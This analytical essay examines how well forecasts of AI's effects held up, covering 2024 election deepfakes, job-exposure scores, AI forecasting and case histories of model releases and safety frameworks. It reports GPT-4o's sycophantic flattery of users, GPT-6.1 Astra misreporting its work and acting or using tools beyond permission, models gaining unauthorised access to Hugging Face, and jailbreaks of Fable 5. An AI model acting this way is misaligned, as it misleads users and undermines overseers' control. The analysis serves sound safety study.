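Nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called false information the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. In *Harmful Hallucinations*, McKay, Tenove and colleagues wrote that 2024 was shaping up to be the "Year of Deepfake Elections". A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

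The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, however, had predicted that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, because it makes false content cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute.

The sceptics were closer to the truth about AI's effect on elections. According to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024), a team at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that such content had no meaningful effect on the results in Britain, France or the European Parliament. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* reports that the same team found much more viral AI disinformation in the American campaign, though still a moderate amount. In evidence to the British Parliament, the Institute said that there was little misleading AI content compared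 with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with them.

King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* reports an earlier count by the institute, in which researchers had found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections. This count is less useful because the 112 included elections that had not yet happened, so the true share may have been higher.

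In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI in *WIRED* magazine's database of the 2024 elections. They report that 39 involved no intent to deceive. One American candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to speak to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retribution. For each deceptive case, they estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count of misinformation about the American election in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or selectively cut videos, were seven times as common as AI-made content. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have missed many cases, but another list, which started earlier, had only 133 entries.

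The warnings were right about what AI could produce. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* describes how a street magician made a fake recording of President Biden's voice, which a political consultant used in calls telling people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The recording took 20 minutes to make and cost a dollar. But Weidinger and colleagues point out that whether a false output deceives anyone depends on who sees it and in what setting, and that any wider damage depends on things like fact-checking and trusted news sources.

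Good evidence about these later steps already existed. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. A forecaster who started from these results would have expected most fakes to change few votes. Better use of existing research would have avoided much of the error, so the failure of the strongest warnings gives only limited support to the open-ended view.

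Some votes may also have changed even where researchers found no evidence of a changed result. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* points to last-minute fakes designed to keep people from voting. One of these could change the result of a very close local race without researchers being able to detect its effect.

### Did the warnings help?

Merton pointed out that a warning can prevent what it predicts. The consultant behind the Biden calls faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the calls. *WIRED*'s database may contain few deceptive fakes partly because people feared such penalties. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, to limit legal and reputational risks. Some AI companies also restricted what their chatbots would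 say about the American election.

This probably explains some of the shortage of fakes. It explains their small effect less convincingly, because political persuasion was already difficult before anyone warned about AI. Regulators also had rules against deceptive automated calls long before 2024. Researchers could learn more by comparing similar countries with and without laws on deepfakes.

The warnings may also have done some harm. The Atlantic Council (2024) describes how, after months of warnings about AI fakes, a claim went viral that genuine photographs of Kamala Harris's campaign crowds were fake. Researchers had predicted this kind of effect and called it the "liar's dividend", because it lets public figures dismiss real evidence as AI-made. A study that measures only whether fakes changed votes would miss this effect.

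Some of the predicted effects may come later. In a survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics in 2024, so that year's elections hardly tested the worry that chatbots would change voters' opinions through long conversations. In experiments, such conversations have changed people's minds on several subjects, although the participants were paid to take part. But supporters of a warning that has no date can always say that the harm is still to come.

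AI was also a campaign issue in the 2026 American midterms. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills that people blamed on data centres. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the issue did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. These analyses concern AI as a political issue, so they don't show whether fakes had more effect than in 2024. Voters' opinions of AI itself were missing from the earlier debate. Simon and Altay had sorted the common arguments about AI's risks to elections into six kinds, and none covered those opinions.

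### Predicting jobs from tasks

Predictions about employment often start from exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task took without lowering its quality. Some tasks qualified with the model alone, and others only if somebody built extra software around it. In the simplest form of one of their scores, the second group counts half:

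$$E = \frac{n_1 + 0.5\,n_2}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks in the occupation, $n_1$ the number that qualify with the model alone, and $n_2$ the number that need extra software. If a medical secretary has 20 tasks, of which 8 qualify with the model alone and 4 with extra software, the score is 50%.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. They did not predict when this would happen, and they warned that their estimates don't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them.

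Some simple arithmetic shows why it can't. Suppose that medical secretaries spend half their time on tasks that AI makes twice as fast. The same work now takes 75% as much time. If $D$ is the amount of work that clinics want done, relative to before, the number of secretaries they need, again relative to before, is

$$L = 0.75D$$

The same exposure score can accompany a fall or a rise in the number of secretaries clinics need, depending on how the amount of work changes. If the amount of work stays the same, clinics need 25% fewer secretaries. If cheaper administration lets them see a third more patients, and the work grows in proportion, they need as many secretaries as before. If the work doubles, they need 50% more.

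Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America. This rules out only the early end of Amodei's range, which runs until 2030. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" also has several years left.

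### What has happened to young workers

Studies published in 2026 found signs of an effect on young people's employment, but they don't all agree. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, but it found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed.

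The French findings are compatible with each other because a change in hiring affects the size of a workforce slowly. If an employer that normally replaces 10% of its staff each year hires a fifth fewer people, its workforce shrinks by only 2% in the first year. Someone looking for a first job would notice the change well before it appeared in total employment.

Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reports that Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. AI can't easily explain the fall in those jobs, so something else, such as a weaker economy, must have contributed. The same cause could have affected exposed jobs more than other jobs in the United States and France. For example, higher interest rates after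 2022 may have hurt software companies more than hospitals, and software companies employ many people in exposed jobs.

So far, exposure scores have been of some use in showing where to look for effects. They didn't show that the effects would be concentrated among the young, because an occupation's score is the same for workers of all ages. Amodei's focus on entry-level jobs was better in this respect, but the Stanford gap is much smaller than the loss of half of those jobs and hasn't come with mass unemployment.

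Exposure scores also leave out jobs that AI creates, because they only consider which existing tasks a language model could do. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend. The two numbers don't cancel out, because a dismissed graphic designer can't easily become an electrician, and companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

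### Would better forecasters help?

AI has recently become very good at forecasting. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in spring 2025. AI systems also took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026).

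A developer could therefore get good forecasts on hundreds of questions before each release, at little cost. But forecasts that score well on average may still fail on the most important questions. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable language models make worse forecasts "when it matters most".

Contest questions also differ from those that arise when deciding whether to release an AI system. They usually resolve within months, so forecasters soon learn from their mistakes, but nobody has a track record of predicting how ten years of using chatbots affects people's judgement. Contest questions also need clear answers, which "Will AI damage democracy?" doesn't have. An organiser might instead ask whether a court will annul an election because of a deepfake. Forecasters could answer that question correctly every year while public trust declined for other reasons connected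 with AI.

A developer also needs to compare two futures. If $Y$ is a harmful event, the developer wants to know

$$P(Y \mid \text{release}) - P(Y \mid \text{no release})$$

Forecasters can give one probability for an outcome if a developer releases a model and another if it doesn't, but they can check only one of these forecasts, because only one of the two will happen. A forecaster could therefore be accurate about what happens after releases and still be wrong about how much of it the releases caused. Forecasters can use a similar method for warnings that might prompt governments to prevent the predicted harm, giving one probability if governments act and another if they don't. If a government then passes a law, the second forecast becomes impossible to check, but the law doesn't make it wrong.

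Skill at answering questions also doesn't help with effects nobody has asked about. In 2023, a good forecaster could probably have estimated the chance that data centres would become an issue in the 2026 midterms, but only if somebody had thought to ask. Language models could help by listing thousands of possible effects, turning them into dated questions and giving each a probability. This would solve much of the problem with lists in which everything sounds plausible. The method would work less well for effects unlike anything in the models' training data.

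Song and colleagues count updating forecasts with usage data and field tests as part of research on AI's social effects. A developer can estimate the chance of a surprise from its record of rollbacks, and forecasters could estimate it too. Before each release, the developer would publish its list of expected effects and ask forecasters how likely the developer is to change the model or its rules within a year because of something not on the list. After several releases, it could compare these probabilities with what happened.

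## Case histories of release decisions

Developers have sometimes published enough about a release decision for outsiders to compare the developers' expectations with what happened. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and include a slow release, a rollback, a restricted release and a cancellation. The companies wrote most of the records and had an interest in how readers would judge the decisions.

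### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue almost any text a user typed, sometimes coherently for more than a page. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of the model's samples were reasonable on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical subjects. OpenAI expected people to use such models for writing assistants, dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition. It feared they would also use them to write misleading news, impersonate people, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It added that there might be other malicious uses it couldn't yet anticipate.

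OpenAI released only a much smaller version and called this decision an experiment. It wanted to limit who had the full model at first and give people time to discuss the implications. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, so it wasn't trying to keep the ability secret. In May it adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and sharing the largest ones early with selected research partners.

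| Month in 2019 | Largest version released | What other developers could do by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Some had the skills to reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many could train a model like the one OpenAI was releasing |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters |
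| November | 1.5 billion | Others had released larger language models |

Many language researchers disliked the original decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention. In August 2019, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* reported that some AI researchers had dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt, while others had defended it as a smart precaution.

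The staged release of GPT-2 did produce useful evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. OpenAI reported in November that the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies.

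OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. Most of the articles it flagged could still be by people if machine-written articles were rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one article in 100 is machine-written and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of articles by people. Out of 10,000 articles, it would flag 95 by machines and 495 by people, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more.

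By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had found no actual cases and no code written for the purpose. This is only weak evidence that the model was harmless, because people could run the downloaded versions privately and the full version wasn't yet public. But the widespread GPT-2 propaganda that people had feared didn't follow the full release either, so the nine-month delay probably prevented little direct harm. By the end, the delay restricted almost no one, since larger models were available elsewhere. OpenAI finished the planned stages mainly to give other developers a complete example to study.

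A developer that plans a staged release also has to keep control of the weights between stages. According to Solaiman, Stability AI first hosted Stable Diffusion and meant to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

The successor, GPT-3, was a better test of OpenAI's fears, because the company hosted it from June 2020 and could watch for misuse. OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mostly for influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion, but many of these actors wanted other material, such as advertisements for dubious medical products or role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's outputs, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study found that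 the caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules.

OpenAI's February 2019 list of possible misuses included both spam and abusive content, but the company misjudged how common they would be. As a result, it designed its first rules and detection systems around the wrong problem. The mistake was partly avoidable. Spam was already far more common online than state propaganda, so a forecaster who started from existing abuse would probably have ranked the risks differently.

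OpenAI's list of good uses had a larger gap, since it left out programming. Within six months of the announcement, DeepTabNine was using GPT-2 to complete programmers' code, and programming later became one of the most important uses of language models.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company didn't announce the change in advance because it expected users to find it fairly subtle. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the aim was to make the model's personality feel more intuitive and effective. Instead, the model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) described uncritical praise for almost any idea, as well as reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive plans.

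OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes testing the update with automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety evaluations, and hands-on trials by experienced staff. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive response in the A/B test.

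OpenAI later concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have together made the model more sycophantic. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

This also helps explain why the A/B test failed. It measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and how much people used the model. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on these measures, whether through better answers or flattery. Like part of the training, the test couldn't distinguish the two, so the good result was much weaker evidence than it appeared. A larger trial with the same measurements would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. This small stage of the release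 therefore had little chance of revealing the harm.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The correction was fast, but around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and some may already have acted on the model's encouragement.

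OpenAI could have foreseen this failure. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance. But its release process included no test for sycophancy, so what staff knew didn't reach the people deciding on the launch in a form that could stop it.

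OpenAI's surprise at how people used ChatGPT is easier to excuse. The company said it had learned how many people were now asking for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. The same flattery does more damage when someone asks whether to stop taking a medicine than when they ask for comments on a poem. OpenAI's estimate of the seriousness of sycophancy was therefore out of date, even though nobody had changed the model's purpose.

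OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when other measurements looked good. Until then, it had mostly used its deception tests to track progress.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu at the same time. It presented the change as an upgrade, and GPT-5 did outperform GPT-4o on most tests of ability, but many users protested. Some had built working routines around the old model, while others described losing it as losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much some of the model's qualities mattered to people.

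Withdrawing a model can have unplanned effects because people have adapted to it. Comparing GPT-4o's answers with those of its replacement couldn't have predicted the protest, because part of what people missed was their own history with GPT-4o. A developer that measured only sycophancy might even have counted the loss of a very warm model as an improvement with no downside.

OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of reaction. It had earlier warned about social relationships with GPT-4o, and in 2023 users of the companion app Replika had protested when its maker restricted romantic conversations. The size of the reaction was harder to predict, but OpenAI could have been careful without knowing it, by keeping both models available for a few months and watching how many people kept choosing the old one. This would have followed Collingridge's advice to keep alternatives open, which applies to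 withdrawals as well as launches.

The reversal was quick because OpenAI was still offering the model to developers through its API. If OpenAI had needed the hardware for something else, users would have had much less leverage.

### Claude Mythos

Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. It worried first about its own systems and, according to the model's system card, held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. It had never held such a review before. The model passed, and wide internal use began on 24 February 2026.

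The tests then showed a large jump in hacking ability. The model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders can use this ability to find and fix flaws, but attackers can use it too. In April, Anthropic released the model only to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It later extended access to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

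The system card states that Anthropic's written policy on catastrophic risks didn't require this restriction. The company had set thresholds in advance for dangers such as biological weapons and automated AI research, but it restricted the model because of what it found in testing. A developer that restricted models only when its written thresholds required it would have released this one. Planning still helped, because Anthropic had tests of hacking ability and took the results seriously.

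The system card also lists problems with Anthropic's checks. Late in the evaluation, the company found oversights that could have led it to underestimate Mythos Preview's abilities and trust the model's written reasoning too much. The model got nearly perfect scores on many of the most objective tests, so Anthropic had to rely more on staff impressions and on trends across models. Anthropic called it the company's best-aligned model so far, but said its rare misbehaviour could be very concerning because it was so capable. The company had noticed some of the problems in its safety processes only after using the model internally.

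On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The new safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When they do, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to bypass the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

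Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. The US government learned of this and, on 12 June, banned access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls and Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the method in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

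According to Anthropic, much weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same code, so the method had given nobody a new ability. If that is right, Anthropic's technical forecast held up well. At launch, it had said that preventing all jailbreaks was probably impossible and that its safeguards would sometimes block harmless requests. But it hadn't planned for the government's response. Its launch announcement set out what subscribers would get until 22 June and how they would pay from 23 June, but nobody could use the model on either date.

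Anthropic had some reason to expect government interest, because it had been working with officials for weeks on a new executive order about advanced AI. But no agreed standard existed for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government acts, so even a well-informed forecaster would have had little basis for predicting the government's response. Anthropic and several partners have since proposed a scale that rates a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to obtain. If governments adopted such a scale, developers could better predict their reactions.

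### Did delaying Mythos do good?

Anthropic said it delayed general release to let defenders use the model first and to allow time to build safeguards for the public. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that he thought a general release in April would have caused chaos, because attackers would have gained exploits for nearly all important software.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay written while Fable 5 was suspended, takes the opposite view. It argues that the most dangerous step is a company's internal use of a model to build its successor. The successor may inherit any bad goals the model has, and by the time the company considers a public release, it may be too late to intervene. Delaying the public release does not make this step safer. It also widens the gap between the AI that the company has and the AI that everyone else can examine, which leaves society less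 prepared and concentrates power in the company. The essay therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

Anthropic used the model heavily before the public had access to it, for writing code, generating data and other work by agents, according to a risk report from the company. Fifteen weeks passed between the start of wide internal use and the release of Fable 5. Anthropic let outside groups, including government bodies, test the model in the meantime, but the essay argues that such limited access loses most of the benefits of a public release.

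The essay also concedes that delaying the first models that could help with catastrophic misuse probably lowers the risk in the short term. It says that perhaps the biggest downside of public release is faster AI research by rivals, who can use a released model in their own work or train on its outputs. And it grants that delaying public releases could be a step towards delaying internal ones.

Part of the disagreement is about which harms count. According to the essay, Mythos posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe, which may well be right. But criminals with exploits for every major browser could do enormous damage without causing a global catastrophe, and this was the harm that Anthropic cited. A release in February or March would also have come before the safeguards that Anthropic considered strong enough in June. The case for delaying a model with these abilities by a few months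 seems stronger than the case against. The essay's argument is stronger for models that can do most of the work of building their successors, and for delays that become routine.

The value of the head start depends on how many serious flaws the defenders fixed before attackers had a similar model from any source. Anthropic said in its June announcement that the programme had helped secure critically important software, but it gave no figures. Even a count of fixed flaws would not show how many of them attackers would have found and used.

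### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model would do without human help. On 28 September, news came out that OpenAI had cancelled the release.

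*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, citing comments by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, to the *Wall Street Journal*. The model wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and avoiding laziness, or giving up at an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had reportedly become less lazy.

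The planning view worked as intended here. OpenAI had named the behaviours that mattered, measured them before release, and changed its decision because of the results. In doing so, it kept the promise it made after the GPT-4o update to let problems such as deception block a launch. The kind of fault was foreseeable, since a model that tries harder to finish a task has more occasions to overstep. Comparing the two models made the decision easier, because OpenAI only had to see that the new one was worse than its predecessor in two important respects, and didn't have to estimate how much harm the release would do.

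Cancelling also caused fairly little disruption. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, so they only missed out on an improvement. A developer whose only model failed the same tests would have been under much more pressure to find reasons to release it.

Nobody knows what effects the release would have had. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli supported the decision but noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. The tests measured how often it misbehaved in situations that OpenAI had chosen. Real users might have given it less access and checked its work, or they might have trusted it with their email and bank accounts because it finished tasks so well. The cancellation also gave up some benefits, since the model was less lazy and would have done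 some tasks better.

By cancelling the release, OpenAI also gave up the data that could have shown whether its tests exaggerated the danger, just as a bank that rejects a loan applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. A developer whose tests are too strict may keep rejecting acceptable models without finding out, whereas releasing a model that the tests wrongly passed will at least produce complaints. OpenAI could recover some of the missing information by running the cancelled model on replayed conversations or low-risk internal tasks, but neither would show how customers would have responded.

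In the same collection, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, also warned that if OpenAI trains a model until it passes the evaluations its predecessor failed, the pass may show only that the model has learned those evaluations. He wanted evidence that the improvement holds in other situations, and independent oversight of how companies make such decisions.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal evaluation gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) lists this among several incidents that year. The incident shows that an AI system can affect outsiders before its developer has decided whether to release it.

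### Uneventful releases and hindsight

People write case histories about releases that went wrong or caused an argument. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, and only the one from April 2025 became famous. A reader who knows only the famous cases will overestimate how often tests mislead developers. There is also some bias in the opposite direction, because a harm that nobody traced to a model has no case history.

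The missing cases make it hard to judge warning signs. The GPT-4o update alone can't show whether a company should stop a launch whenever its expert testers feel uneasy. Suppose a company makes 100 updates and five go badly. Its testers feel uneasy about four of those five, but also about 19 of the 95 that go well. Only four of the 23 uneasy reports, or about 17%, come before a failure. Someone who studied only the five failures would see unease in 80% of them and think it a reliable sign. Stopping at every uneasy report might still be sensible, because delaying an update by a week does little harm, but the company needs records of its successful updates to know how many of them the policy would delay.

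Knowing how a release turned out also changes how the earlier evidence looks. The testers' remark that GPT-4o felt slightly off seems obviously important now, but before the launch it was a vague impression that conflicted with several favourable measurements. Hindsight can also make caution look foolish. thezvi observes that the fear of GPT-2 sounds funny today, although it was reasonable when OpenAI didn't know what effect such a model would have. A precaution against a 5% risk will look unnecessary 95% of the time, even if it was right to take it.

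A case history also can't show what would have happened if the developer had decided differently. GPT-2 did little visible harm after its full release, but the delay may have been useless, or it may have given people time to prepare. The same problem applies to Mythos, however much Anthropic publishes.

A single case can still refute a general claim. The GPT-4o update shows that a model can pass its tests and please its trial users yet be unfit for release. Estimating how often this happens would require a list of all releases, including uneventful ones, and a record of what the developer expected from each.

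Expectations that a developer wrote down before a release are especially valuable, because nobody can adjust them to fit the outcome. Anyone can compare OpenAI's 2019 list of likely uses and misuses with what people later did. But the testers' doubts about GPT-4o became public only after the rollback, when OpenAI already knew which of their remarks mattered.

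## What release procedures and laws assume

Each rule in a company's safety policy depends on something the company expects to be able to measure, notice or undo. Lawmakers have adopted many of these expectations. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that developers' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### Capability thresholds

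OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set capability thresholds for the most serious risks from their models. Staff choose a danger, such as biological weapons, and describe an ability that would make it much worse. They then design tests that measure this ability indirectly, since they can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company must sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches a "High" threshold before releasing it. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), early evidence suggested that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Since September 2025, its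 *Frontier Safety Framework* has called for a safety case review before the company launches a model that has reached one, and before some large-scale internal uses.

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold can be difficult. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns the automation of AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automation is a plausible cause. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective scale (a combination of computing power and better methods) by $g$ each year, doubling its speed multiplies the scale by $g^2$ each year. In Anthropic's example, a ninefold yearly increase becomes an 81-fold one. Anthropic can estimate $g$ from earlier years, but it also has to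 judge how fast progress would be now without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how uncertain such judgements are. METR had a private version of the risk report and much other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. In February, Anthropic had written that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Its first policy had called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, the company admitted that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence.

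OpenAI handles this uncertainty by erring on the side of caution. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, a low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. The company has still treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. This seems right for catastrophic risks, although false alarms can lead to safeguards that block users' harmless requests.

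A threshold describes what a model can do, which is easier to predict than what people will do with it. A model reaches OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year stops the threshold from rising each time a rival releases a better model, but it also means the test doesn't estimate how much difference a new release would make today.

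Thresholds don't cover most kinds of harm, which are left to other procedures. OpenAI's framework is meant to satisfy California's law, among others, and covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The hypothetical chatbot that harmed 50 people a week would probably not qualify, however long the harm continued, because it would harm each person in a separate conversation. Companies can still act on dangers that their thresholds don't cover, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but the decision then depends on the judgement of whoever is in charge.

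Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026, it replaced this with plans that it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and separate recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic thereby accepts an important point from the open-ended view, that the effect of holding a model back depends on how rivals respond. But the change also makes the thresholds less useful for predicting what Anthropic will do. It still makes one firmer commitment, which is that if it clearly leads with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk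 is contained.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that aviation and nuclear power already use them. The developer has to explain why the tests and safeguards together make the system safe, so passing a fixed set of tests is not enough.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this kind about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers would reject. One of its eight main claims is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have escaped Anthropic's notice. The report supports this claim with evidence from earlier models, deliberately bad training runs, the way Anthropic trained the current models,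 and its alignment tests. It also claims that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

That last claim matters a great deal. Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the yearly chances of catastrophe from the threats on the developer's list, and let $u$ be the chance from everything else. If these chances are small, the total is roughly

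$$u + \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

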